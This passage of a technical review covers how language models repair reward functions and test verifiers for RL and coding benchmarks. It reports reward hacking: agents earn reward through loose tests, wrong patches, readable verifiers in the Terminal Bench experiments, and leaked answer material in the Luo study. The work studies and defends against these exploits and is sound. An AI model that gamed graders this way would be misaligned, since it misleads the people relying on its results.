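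In another experiment, the agents designed all the parts at once instead of one after another. The correction step remained and at least 90% of the environments ran, but no policy succeeded at reaching or lifting.

### Repairs guided by trial runs

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the results of short training runs. Their main tests were grid puzzles that reward an agent only for completing the task. In DoorKey-8×8, for instance, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, wrote the shaping rewards.

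1. The model writes a reward function from a description of the puzzle.
2. An agent trains with this function for 500 episodes.
3. If the agent succeeds in fewer than 95% of episodes, a program compares its average reward and success rate with fixed thresholds and produces a diagnosis.
4. The model receives its old code, the training results, the diagnosis and a general list of common mistakes, and writes a new version.
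5. After at most three revisions, a new agent trains from scratch for 3,000 episodes.

The model's first attempts repeatedly failed in two ways. In the first, which Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, small rewards on every step add up to more than the reward for the task. One function gave the agent 0.02 for each step forward, so the agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. In the second, the model misunderstood the interface, for example by using the wrong action numbers or reading information that the environment didn't provide. More rarely, the bonuses seemed too small to guide the agent.

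The program reports possible reward hacking if the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. It reports weak shaping if the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%. A third rule detects stalled progress, but it needs more than 1,000 episodes, so it could not apply to the 500-episode runs.

In one DoorKey run, the first reward function gave the agent 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step it held the key. Holding the key for 100 steps would earn four times as much as opening the door. The agent succeeded in 29% of episodes. The model removed the bonus for holding the key and rewarded the agent for getting farther across the grid, which raised success to 67%. It then increased the bonuses and added more rewards for exploring, and success reached 78%. The final version dropped the exploration rewards and penalised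 the agent for staying still too long. Success rose to 99%, but that figure comes from the full training run, which was six times as long as the trial runs.

Wang and colleagues compared the procedure with several alternatives, mostly with ten random seeds each.

| Reward function | DoorKey-8×8 success | KeyCorridor success |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| No shaping, 4,500 episodes | 4.7% | 12.9% |
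| Model's first version | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Model's first version, 4,500 episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Best of three separate versions | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revised using training results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised using results and the list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised using results, list and diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by a person | 100.0% | 29.2% |

DoorKey's rise from 2.3% to 97.6% measures the value of having a good shaping reward at all. Revising the model's first version raised the result from 58.3% to 97.6%. On KeyCorridor, a harder puzzle that also involves a key, revision raised it from 31.2% to 86.7%.

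Revising the functions took up to 1,500 extra episodes of trial runs, but the extra training doesn't explain the improvement. Training for 4,500 episodes without revisions hardly changed the result on DoorKey and reached only 54.8% on KeyCorridor. Choosing the best of three separate versions, with the same total number of episodes, achieved much of the gain, and the differences between that method and the full procedure could be due to chance.

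The general list of mistakes seems to have helped more than the specific diagnosis. Adding the list raised success on KeyCorridor by 59 points. Adding the diagnosis raised it by another 16, which is too little to rule out chance with ten seeds.

Results varied widely between seeds. On DoorKey, most of this variation came from the reward function rather than from training. When Wang and colleagues trained ten agents on the same function, the standard deviation of their success rates was 0.3 points, compared with 47.5 points when they trained one agent on each of ten functions. On KeyCorridor, success rates with the fully revised functions had a standard deviation of 28.5 points, and five smaller reruns with the standard settings averaged between 35% and 71%. The headline figure of 86.7% may therefore be optimistic.

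The revisions also failed to help on some puzzles. On one where the agent must avoid lava, the agent reached 54.4% with the revisions, compared with 64.4% without shaping.

### Better instructions and stronger models

The first comparison gave the revised functions an unfair advantage, because the model saw the list of common mistakes only when it revised. In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave the models the list and a complete description of the interface from the start. They compared each first version with its revision, and used two stronger models as well as Haiku.

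| Model | Puzzle | First version | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Five of the six averages rose, but none of the changes is statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons. Opus 5's improvement on KeyCorridor came from four of the ten seeds, and the other six did not change. With the complete description, no function used invalid action numbers or undocumented information, so better documentation prevented at least the interface errors that an automatic check could detect.

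Wang and colleagues also tried a simple search that used the same number of model calls and training episodes. Haiku wrote two functions, the program picked the better one after trial runs, and Haiku revised it twice without a diagnosis. Full training then used the best function. The search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. Both averages are higher than those for Haiku's revisions with a diagnosis, though again the differences could be due to chance.

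This evidence has little bearing on repairing a hand-written reward function before training. The model saw a separate success rate from a trial run, which a reviewer who only reads the code doesn't have. It could also freely rewrite its own function, whereas the weights in a hand-written one may reflect what the designer wants.

### When the diagnosis is a false alarm

The rule for detecting reward hacking wrongly flagged every trial run on HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated walking and hopping tasks. These tasks reward speed and have no definition of success, so the code always recorded a success rate of zero, while average rewards were around 2,000, far above the threshold of 0.5. The model responded to the false reports by removing parts of the reward that had been working.

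On HalfCheetah, the average return was 2,040 after these revisions and 2,190 with the model's first version, a difference well within the variation between seeds. The evidence of failure is clearer on Hopper, where training with the revised functions gave a return of 525, compared with 882 for the environment's standard reward over the same total number of episodes.

Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that flags a problem if the return falls or stays flat during the trial run. This stopped the false alarms but did not clearly improve the results. The Hopper agent reached a return of 472, although its final training run was shorter than the one that reached 882. The agent seems to have needed longer training more than a different reward.

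The same rule may have caused unneeded changes on KeyCorridor, where success rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers removed it. But this comparison used only three seeds, and differences this large can evidently occur by chance, since success in the same experiment fell from 71% to 18% when they removed the rule for stalled progress, which could not have applied.

### Do explanations help a model repair an agent?

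A model might make better repairs if it understood why the agent behaves as it does. Many tools try to explain agents, for example by splitting the reward into its parts or marking which inputs affected a decision. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark to test whether such tools help. The paper describes the design but has no results, because it leaves the first trial to later work.

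A language model would do the fixing, not a person. The researchers suggest a leading model such as Claude Opus 4.8, which could read the code, run experiments, retrain the agent and use one explanation tool as often as it liked within a budget. They would insert a known fault into the environment or training code and score the repair by how much of the lost performance it recovers:

score = (repaired − broken) / (original − broken).

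A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the agent performs as well as it did before the fault. Each combination of fault and tool would have at least six runs. For comparison, some models would receive no explanation tool and others a plain description of the fault.

Several of the planned faults concern the interface. In one small grid, a large treasure is worth 10 and a small one is worth 1. Clipping rewards at 1 would make them equally valuable, and reducing the large reward to 1.5 would give the agent little reason to walk far for it. Another fault, a step penalty, would encourage the agent to hover near small treasures. In a simulated data centre, a sensor would read 5°C too high.

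Rachum and colleagues expect at least one explanation tool to make repairs worse, because it may draw attention to a true detail that isn't the cause of the error. They cite an earlier study of ordinary program repair in which giving models full execution records helped in only two of six cases.

The scoring rule measures only the agent's performance and doesn't require the language model to identify the fault. This is a drawback for studying wrong repairs, because a change that compensates for an error could score as well as one that removes it.

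### Correct repairs that may not change the policy

*LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) examined a repair to an action function in Connect Four, a game in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. A small language model chose the moves. If it made three invalid attempts, the action function picked a legal column instead. On one board, two columns would have won immediately, but the model proposed a full column and the action function then picked a losing move.

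Luan and colleagues wrote a rule that plays a winning column, if one exists, whenever the action function has to choose. They replayed recorded games up to the mistake and applied the rule, which turned 20 losses into wins. All 20 games had reached the same board, so they amount to one test case. The researchers did not play new games with the repaired code.

The repair is correct for that board, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the model would be just as likely to propose a full column if given the same board again. With further training, if the action function turns an invalid proposal into a win and the learning algorithm credits the proposal, the model will learn to make more invalid proposals.

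A corrected reward may also have little effect on what the agent learns. In the same project, another language model had scored 9,954 combinations of positions and moves in advance, and had given positive scores to 556 of the 3,444 avoidable mistakes. Correcting those scores would improve the reward only when the program found a stored score, which in the first set of training runs happened in 34% of lookups with one type of agent and 43% with another.

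For the language model agents, the learning rule further limited the effect of a corrected reward. According to the project's description of the training, bad results should have made the recorded moves less likely, but Luan and colleagues found from the records that the model learned to imitate a teacher's moves whatever the result. The imitation had a weight of 1.25 after one good batch and 0.25 after a bad one. A corrected reward could make the imitation stronger or weaker, but it couldn't teach the model to avoid a move.

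Another experiment compared three rewards for a small neural network. Agents rewarded only for the result of the game won 57.2% of their games. Adding a rule-based reward for good moves reduced this to 46.7%, and reversing the sign of that added reward reduced it to 2.8%. Correcting the reversed sign would therefore greatly improve the win rate, but removing the added reward would improve it more. The experiment used only three seeds, and on one of them the correct sign did as well as no added reward.

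The reward's wrong sign was obvious after 100 training steps. In an earlier experiment with only five updates per run, agents trained with the reversed reward won 58 of 150 games, and agents trained with the correct reward won 56.

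## Which tests catch a wrong repair before training?

A repaired verifier must reject the attempts that wrongly earned reward and still accept every legitimate solution. The same applies to a graded reward function, where rejecting an attempt means scoring it below the legitimate solutions.

Suppose a language model repairs the delivery task by ending the episode at the second pickup, so that the robot can't keep collecting the pickup bonus. With the parcel two cells from the start, a robot that picks it up twice now earns only 1.5 and the scripted delivery still earns 10, so the repair appears to meet both conditions. But a robot that puts the parcel down too early can no longer pick it up again and deliver it, even though the designer never required a delivery without mistakes. The script can't reveal this problem because it picks up the parcel only once.

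Designers can't run every legitimate solution, so they have to test the second condition on a sample. The sample can include the reference solution, other solutions known to be correct, and new attempts at the task.

Another language model, asked whether the repair is right, can only predict what would happen if it ran. The prediction may be wrong, and two similar models may make the same mistake about the task. Running the repaired verifier on a known wrong attempt and a known correct one shows directly whether it rejects the first and accepts the second.

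### Tests that fail the correct solution

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* shows how much a model's opinion can differ from the result of running the code. The audit used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent receives a bug report and writes a patch (a set of edits to the code). One model looked for wrong patches that passed each task's tests. Where it found them, a model wrote more tests to block them.

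In the main version of the procedure, a program ran each new test on the reference solution and discarded any that failed. A language model then judged three times whether each remaining test would catch the wrong patch, and the majority verdict stood. Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) failed. In a run without the reference-solution check, the judge had approved tests with similar faults. One expected a function to decode special characters when its purpose is to encode them.

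The figure of 61.9% has not changed since the first version of the paper, but others have.

| Result | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that accept a wrong patch | 14 of 49 | 11 of 49 |
| New tests that fail the reference solution | 65 of 105 | 65 of 105 |
| Tasks repaired without the reference check | 10 of 11 | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks repaired with the reference check | 9 of 11 | 2 of 8 |

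The share of tasks that accept a wrong patch fell from the 28.5% that Gupta and Joshi cite to 22.4%. On three tasks, the supposedly wrong patches that passed behaved like the reference solution. These three were among the 11 tasks selected for repair, so eight of the 11 needed it.

The number of repairs fell mainly because the first version relied on the judge, whereas the current version runs each new test on both the reference solution and the wrong patch. Without the reference check, the judge considered seven of the eight tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Across four runs of the procedure, 61 of the judge's approvals could be checked by running the tests, and 30 were wrong. In 14 of these, the new test failed the reference solution. In the other 16, it passed both the reference solution and the wrong patch, an error that running tests on the reference solution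 alone would not have found.

The repair program also contained two silent errors. In the run with the reference check, it read patches from a file that a later experiment had overwritten, so most of the new tests targeted patches other than the confirmed ones. The result of two repairs out of eight therefore partly reflects this mistake. A separate checking script applied the parts of a patch that fitted, ignored the rest and still ran the tests.

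The first version also cited a gap in pass rates as evidence for its findings, but this evidence is weak. Across 134 models, the pass rate was 14.1 points higher on tasks the audit had flagged than on other tasks of similar difficulty, and flagging tasks at random produces a gap that large 8% of the time.

The share of tasks found to accept a wrong patch also depends on which model searches for one. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found wrong patches that passed on 57.8% of the tasks when it could see part of the reference solution, and on 32.0% when it couldn't. All 49 tasks came from only two software projects.

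In later work for the same paper, a model repaired tests for SWE-smith, a public set of training records. Language models judged that 324 patches in these records had earned reward without fixing the problem. For 290 of them, the model wrote a test that the reference solution passed and the wrong patch failed. No test met both conditions for the other 34.

### Patches that are wrong on purpose

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked a much larger collection of programming tasks before training. Each task has an issue describing the change someone wants, a reference solution and a set of tests. The usual check runs the tests on the code before and after the reference solution is applied, and accepts the task if they fail before and pass after. Of 21,099 tasks, 17,861 passed. But the check covers only two versions of the code, so it can't show what reward a different patch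 would earn.

An agent based on the language model Qwen3.8-27B therefore wrote what Liu and colleagues call counterfactual patches and scored them with the program that computes the training reward.

- **Plausible but wrong:** the agent writes a patch that someone might produce from the issue alone, such as one that fixes only the example mentioned there. If the patch earns full reward, the tests are too loose.
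- **Correct but different:** the agent solves the issue in another way than the reference solution does. If this patch earns nothing, the tests are too strict.

The agent reached these verdicts on the 17,861 tasks:

| Verdict | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too loose | 5,351 | 30.0% |
| Tests too strict | 3,143 | 17.6% |
| Tests check something else | 885 | 5.0% |
| Reference solution does not fully fix the issue | 926 | 5.2% |
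| Tests require behaviour that the issue never mentions | 1,233 | 6.9% |
| No change needed | 6,267 | 35.1% |

The remaining 56 tasks had other problems, mostly errors by the agent.

One task with loose tests asked for a function that inverts black-and-white images. The only test that determined the reward called the function without checking the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned full reward. Another task, with strict tests, concerned an option missing from a program's help text. A patch that added the option earned no reward because the test also required a function to return the text instead of printing it.

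The scores come from running the patches, but the agent still decides which patches count as wrong. Finding one wrong patch that passes doesn't show how many others would, and if the agent finds none, a more capable agent still might.

Liu and colleagues let this agent rewrite only the issue. When a test checks something that the issue omits, either may be at fault. Sometimes the missing requirement is behaviour that users would notice. For example, one issue required a tool to keep existing files after one kind of failure, but two of its three tests required the same after another kind. The agent made the issue more general, which was a fair repair.

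In other cases the test requires the reference solution's particular way of writing the code. Adding that requirement to the issue would change the task from fixing a bug to reproducing someone's code. The agent therefore checks the reference solution and the tests first, and rejects the task if either is faulty. Otherwise, it considers the issue. It can't weaken the tests to make a task acceptable. Its rewrites of the issue may describe what must happen but not how. No second reviewer checked these rewrites.

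### Stricter tests in training

Liu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in two comparisons that changed only the training data. In one, they trained it on either the 7,500 accepted tasks, including those with rewritten issues, or 7,500 mostly rejected tasks from the same mix of sources. The model trained on accepted tasks solved more of SWE-bench Verified at all five points where they compared the two.

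The other comparison evaluated repairs to the tests themselves. A model strengthened the tests for 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks whose tests were too loose. It could read the reference solution, but each new check had to follow from the issue or the software's established public behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained one model with the original tests and another with the stronger ones, both on the same 4,889 tasks.

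After 200 updates, the model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench Verified problems. The model trained with the original tests reached no more than 55.5% in 350 updates, even though it had looked better during training. After 250 updates, it had earned full reward in all eight attempts on 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0% for the model with the stronger tests. Some of the patches that earned it full reward were probably wrong.

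These results support the repairs as a group, but they don't show that each one worked. A program confirmed that the strengthened tests accepted the reference solution and rejected the original faulty code, but it did not run them on the wrong patches that had exposed the problem. Liu and colleagues later added a similar check and have used it on 20 tasks. Most of their training comparisons also used a single random seed.

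### Replay, fresh attempts and a new audit

A designer can use a recorded exploit to test a repair. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, replay the recorded attempt on the repaired task and check that it fails while the reference solution still passes. Agents then attempt the task again, and language models judge any passing attempts using the same standard that exposed the original problem.

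Replaying a recorded attempt was not enough to catch an error in one of the researchers' repairs. The repair removed an agent's access to protected material in a project's history, so the recorded attempt no longer worked. But another copy of the material remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven fresh attempts read it. After the researchers removed that copy, they ran a new set of attempts, of which one passed legitimately and none reached the material.

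Luo and colleagues therefore call a route closed when the recorded attempt no longer obtains the protected information, and a channel closed when no fresh attempt obtains it by any route. The second conclusion holds only for the agents they tested and the number of attempts they allowed.

Fresh attempts also show whether the task is still possible after the repair. In one task, models had to reconstruct a description of a robot arm, and three had found the answer online. After the repair blocked network access, only one of nine fresh attempts passed. If none had passed, Luo and colleagues would have called the task "structurally sealed but not yet validated for reuse".

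A repair must also change something the running environment uses. In another task, the answer appeared in both the project's history and a configuration field that the software ignored. Editing the field would have looked like a repair, but the agent could still have found the answer in the history.

This evidence covers only three tasks, and language models judged the new passes. To test these judges, two of the researchers had labelled 39 passing attempts by hand, using three labels. They agreed on 31 attempts, and the judges matched them on all 31. The comparison provides little evidence of the judges' accuracy on the eight harder cases, where the researchers disagreed.

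### Repairs tested against stronger models

A verifier may have to grade a more capable agent than the model that repaired it. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested whether a weaker model's repairs would still hold. They first moved grading into a separate environment that receives only the files that the agent is supposed to produce. Then they repeated the following steps:

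1. A model that can read the verifier tries to earn reward without doing the task.
2. Another copy of the model repairs the verifier, the agent's environment or the list of files that the verifier receives.
3. A reviewer checks that the repair has not removed an important check or changed the task.
4. A program replays known legitimate solutions.
5. A model attempts the original task without seeing the verifier or the reference solution.

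The repair takes effect only if it passes steps 3 to 5. The next search for weaknesses then starts from the repaired version.

GPT-5.6-Luna ran up to 15 rounds on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The table shows how a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, performed on different versions of the tasks.

| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts that pass | Successful attacks | Successful attacks with verifier visible |
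|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate grading only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One validated repair, based on up to 15 attacks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Repeated, validated repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Repeated repairs without validation | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

The unvalidated repairs blocked the most attacks, but their pass rate for honest attempts was 20 points lower than that of the validated repairs. A designer who measured only successful attacks would choose the repairs that reject the most legitimate solutions.

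When Zeng and colleagues removed only the replays, the honest pass rate fell to 87.6%. Removing only the reviewer or only the fresh attempts did not lower it, perhaps because the checks overlap. But the fresh attempts caught at least one faulty repair that had passed all 11 replays. It left out a file that a new, correct solution needed.

The 63.1% result means a strong model can still usually defeat the verifier if it can read the code. The experiment was limited to tasks that Luna could solve, and a language model decided which successful attempts were attacks. Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained agents in the repaired environments.

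### Inverse reward design

All these methods need a solution that people agree is correct, but when the error is one of intent, people may not agree on one. If the delivery robot's reward function has no penalty for damage, one designer could use a quick, careless delivery as a reference solution while another could consider it a failure.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a function if it leads to good behaviour, by her own standards, in the environment she has in mind:

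P(written function | true objective) ∝ exp(βV).

V is the average value, under the true objective, of the behaviour that the written function produces in that environment. A higher β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible objective.

Suppose the robot can take the shortcut that saves 1.5 in step penalties but breaks one parcel in five. The designer either doesn't care about breakages or considers each one a loss of 10, and the two are equally likely beforehand. She can write the reward function with or without a penalty of 10 for damage. The robot takes the long way if she includes the penalty and the shortcut if she doesn't.

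Compared with the long way, the shortcut is worth 1.5 to a designer who doesn't care about breakages and 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 to one who does. At β = 1, the probability that she leaves out the penalty is

e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + 1) ≈ 0.82 if she doesn't care, and

e^−0.5 / (e^−0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.38 if she does.

If the penalty is missing, the probability that she cares about breakages falls from 0.5 to

0.38 / (0.38 + 0.82) ≈ 0.32.

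For a more reliable designer, with β = 5, it falls to 0.07.

Suppose the building she had in mind has no shortcut. The robot takes the same route with either function, so the missing penalty gives no information about her wishes and the probability stays at 0.5. If the robot later moves to a building with a shortcut, it should be cautious or ask for help.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a similar example, in which a designer writes a reward function for ground covered with grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. A robot that follows the function literally drives straight through the lava, while one that considers the objectives the designer might have intended, and plans cautiously, goes around it.

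A reviewer can apply the same reasoning by asking which situations the designer considered. But the method works only if the list of possible objectives includes the right one and the designer's function worked reasonably well in the environment she had in mind. A coding error can break the second assumption. If the delivery reward tests `delivered(old)`, the best policy is to pick up the parcel repeatedly, and a model that gave too much weight to the designer's function would infer that she wanted this, so it makes sense to look for coding errors first.

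### Choosing between imagined outcomes

A designer can also express what she wants by choosing between outcomes. Collecting real examples can be expensive or dangerous, for instance when an agent controls insulin doses. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, present a method called EARS that uses imagined outcomes instead:

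1. Two language models, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, choose a few measurable quantities. They write code to measure each one and estimate its range.
2. A program generates imagined outcomes, which are lists of totals within these ranges.
3. The program selects a pair whose order is still uncertain given the choices so far. The two outcomes differ in at most two quantities.
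4. A person or a language model chooses the better outcome, and the program updates the weights of the quantities.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. For the delivery robot, let d be the value of a delivery and b the cost of a broken parcel. If the designer prefers 36 deliveries with no breakages to 40 deliveries with three, then

36d > 40d − 3b, so b > 1.33d.

If she also prefers 40 deliveries with one breakage to 36 with none, b must be less than 4d. Further choices narrow the range.

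Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulated pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and road traffic. In one set of experiments, a language model chose between outcomes using a written description of the objectives. They compared the results with reward functions that a model wrote directly from the same description, using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how closely each matched a target function. EARS did better in most cases. On an insulin task that prioritised health, it scored 0.85, against 0.27 for direct writing. But on a traffic task that balanced speed and safe distances, EARS scored about 0 and direct writing scored 0.27.

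More detailed instructions did not reliably solve the problem. On the same insulin task, a model that wrote the function directly from a very detailed description of the target scored 0.21, only slightly above the 0.16 it scored with no description of the objectives.

These averages cover only three runs each. In all the experiments, either a language model or the target function made the choices, so the results don't show whether people can judge imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible. When the target function chose, the main results used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons. At 15 seconds each, 1,000 comparisons would take a person more than four hours. If the models leave out an important quantity in the first step, more comparisons won't restore it.

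A designer can use such choices to test a repair even without a reference solution. For example, she might compare five quick trips that break one parcel with five slower trips that break none. If she prefers the slower trips, the step penalty of 0.4 that stopped the robot from pacing ranks the two sets of trips in the wrong order.

### When to ask, and what human review costs

No published experiment seems to measure when a model reviewing a reinforcement learning environment should ask the designer instead of editing the code, but a simple calculation can help. Let p be the probability that a suspicious line is an error, G the gain from correcting it, L the loss from changing a correct line and c the loss from asking. The calculation assumes the designer knows the right answer and the model's edit would correct a real error.

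Asking is worth pG − c on average, and editing without asking is worth pG − (1 − p)L. The model should therefore edit without asking only if (1 − p)L < c, and should leave the line alone without asking only if pG < c.

If a question takes ten minutes of the designer's time and a wrong edit wastes 20 hours of work, the model should be more than 99% certain before it edits the line without asking.

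Running the code can sometimes confirm an error. If a scripted delivery earns the wrong total reward, the model can show the designer the failed test along with its proposed repair. The designer has to answer questions of intent herself, and she may find it easier to judge an outcome than a number, so it is better to ask "Would you accept one broken parcel in five trips to save 15 steps on each trip?" than "Is a damage penalty of 5 correct?"

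The current version of the coding audit also examines 40 programs that grade scientific results. It alters correct outputs in known ways, such as adding noise or changing their scale, and checks whether the graders still accept them. Five graders accepted results that were clearly wrong. After repair, four of them rejected all the altered results and still accepted the correct one. The fifth, which accepted a map with values 1.34 times too large, remained unrepaired because a specialist would have to decide how much error to allow the scientific method.

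Human review takes many hours and can still miss errors. According to the same audit, engineers spent 404 hours repairing the 2026 benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2 before its release, or about 38 minutes for each of its 642 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then looked for wrong patches that would pass, making one attempt with access to the tests and one without. It found them for 23 of 100 sampled tasks, although language models, not people, judged these patches wrong.

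Running the code first leaves people with less to review. In the repair experiment on SWE-bench Verified, running the new tests on the reference solution would have cut the number to review from 105 to 40, counting only tests that clearly passed or failed.

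## What is gained by letting training runs judge the design?

A designer who can't tell from the code whether an interface will work can train an agent on it and measure how often the agent succeeds. Several systems automate this by having a language model write candidate interfaces, training an agent on each, and using a separate measure of success to choose which to keep. This search can find a working interface without anyone explaining why the others failed, but it needs many training runs and a success measure that somebody has to write.

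### Eureka

Eureka (Ma et al., 2023) popularized this method for reward functions. A language model reads the environment's code and a task description, then writes several reward functions. An agent trains with each one. Eureka keeps the function whose agent scores best on the task's own measure, and the model revises it using statistics on how each reward term changed during training.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such methods, shows one round of Eureka on a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. The model wrote eight reward functions, all of which passed the checks before training. The trained agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%, depending on which reward function was used.

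### LIMEN step by step

LIMEN, the system that Jaswal and colleagues built, searches for the observation and reward functions together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the code.

1. The model receives a description of the task and of the simulator's variables. It writes an observation function, which may return up to 512 numbers, and a reward function.
2. A program checks the syntax, runs both functions and rejects outputs of the wrong shape.
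3. On grid tasks, an agent trains briefly, and LIMEN drops the candidate if the success rate stays below a threshold of 1% to 5%.
4. Three agents with different random seeds train from scratch. Their average success rate is the candidate's fitness score.
5. LIMEN files the candidate in an archive, a table whose cells stand for different observation sizes and different complexities of reward code. Candidates compete within a cell, so a simple interface can survive beside a complicated one that scores higher.
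6. LIMEN picks a parent from the archive, and the model rewrites it. This is the mutation step. The prompt includes the parent's success rate, the best programs so far and the error messages from recent failures.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the search has tried 30 candidates. One search costs between $2 and $11 in model calls and takes up to about seven hours on a single GPU.

Jaswal and colleagues tested LIMEN on three grid puzzles and two simulated robots. In the Easy puzzle, the agent picks up an object. In Medium, it puts one object next to another. In Hard, it searches four rooms for a pyramid, which turns into a ball when picked up, and puts the ball next to a hexagon. A four-legged robot has to stay near its starting point despite random pushes, and a robot arm has to follow a moving target.

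### Changing both functions or only one

After each search, the researchers retrained agents on the winning interface with ten seeds. Success rates reached 99% on Easy and Medium, 85% on Hard, 48% for the four-legged robot and 45% for the arm.

Other searches let LIMEN change only one function. When it could change only the reward, success was 19% on Medium and 1% on Hard. (Another passage in the paper gives 2% and 4%, which supports the same conclusion.) A better reward didn't help much because the default observation shows only a small patch of the grid and doesn't directly encode how the objects relate to each other. When LIMEN could change only the observation, it matched the full search on Medium but never succeeded with the arm, because the agent was rewarded only for complete success and almost never achieved it.

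Changing both the reward and observation functions was the only approach that never failed completely on a task, but it wasn't always the best. With the arm, changing only the reward reached 70%, compared with 45% for changing both. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the search made the arm's observation too complicated.

Feedback from training clearly improved the interfaces. When the model wrote 30 interfaces for each task without seeing any training results, the average success rate was 2.1% on Medium and 0.8% on Hard, and even the best of the 30 performed far worse than the interface LIMEN selected.

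Training can also settle questions on which reviewers might reasonably disagree. An early reward function for the four-legged robot paid for staying near the starting point only if the robot was upright. A later version paid for position even when the robot was tilting, and success rose from 32% to 55%. Je-Gal and colleagues classed a similar condition in a walking reward as a design failure. A training run shows what such a condition costs. (Other parts of this interface changed too, so the condition may not explain the whole gain.)

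### Lucky winners

Scores from a search tend to overstate how well the winning design performs. The arm's best interface scored 67% during the search but 45% after retraining for the same number of steps. The four-legged robot's best interface fell from 55% to 48%.

When a search picks the highest of many noisy scores, the winner will usually score somewhat lower when retrained. Suppose 30 interfaces have a true success rate of 50%, and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The winner will score about 70% on average, although it is no better than the others. Retraining with new seeds, as Jaswal and colleagues did, removes this bias.

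The search also depends on luck. Of five separate searches on Hard, one ended at 76%, one at 69% and three below 10%, so a designer who ran only one would more likely than not have found nothing useful. The 85% result comes from the best of the five, after longer training.

### What the success rate lets through

The winning reward function for Easy, as printed in the paper's supplement, contains a loophole. It pays 10 for picking up the pyramid, and also 1 for every step on which the agent stands in front of the pyramid and faces it. Suppose the agent gets there with 60 steps left. Picking up the pyramid at once returns about 10. Standing still and picking it up on the last step returns

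(1 + γ + … + γ⁵⁸) + 10γ⁵⁹ ≈ 44.7 + 5.5,

or about 50 at γ = 0.99. Jaswal and colleagues write that the extra terms preserve the correct optimal policy, but with this function the best policy is to wait.

An agent that waits still counts as successful, so a success rate of 99% can't show whether the agents wait. They may not, since training was short and an agent that picks up the pyramid early has less reason to discover that waiting increases its reward. A better learning algorithm or a longer run could lead agents to discover it. The reward for the delivery robot that paced beside the door until step 49 had the same fault. A reviewer who looks for rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly would find the pyramid one by reading the code.

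The winning observation functions also use information that a real robot may lack. The arm's observation includes where the target will be up to 1.6 seconds later, which the function calculates from the simulator's parameters for the target's path. The four-legged robot's observation includes the exact force of each push. Both are fine if the policy will only run in the simulator, but they could be information leaks on real hardware. A fitness score measured in the same simulator doesn't penalize them. In the two-door example, a search would select the observation that contains the answer.

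The designer can prevent this by limiting the search to variables that the deployed agent will be able to observe. That again requires a list of those variables, which training can't supply.

### Choosing the learning algorithm too

LIMEN trains every candidate with the same algorithm, so it may reject an interface that would have worked with another, much as trial and error can fit a reward function to one algorithm. *FARL* (Jin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that also chooses the learning algorithm, its settings, the exploration method and the length of training. In one comparison on a small key-and-door puzzle, changing only the algorithm and its settings, with the observation and reward functions fixed, raised the success rate after 300,000 steps from 20% to 100%.

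Stopping early can be just as misleading. With another design for this puzzle, the agent reached the exit in 79.9% of episodes at 75,000 steps, but in only 5.2% by 300,000. With a competing design, it reached the exit in 8.0% of episodes early on and 99.5% by 150,000 steps. A search that kept only the early leader would have discarded the better design. FARL therefore keeps some low-scoring candidates if their intermediate results, such as how often the agent picks up the key, are improving.

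Before training, FARL requests a repair when a program misuses one of its declared inputs or reverses its intended reward direction. For example, it requests one if the model declares a collision term to be a penalty but the code adds reward for collisions. Designers could use the same check on hand-written functions by writing down whether each term should raise or lower the reward. The check can't detect missing terms or terms of the wrong size.

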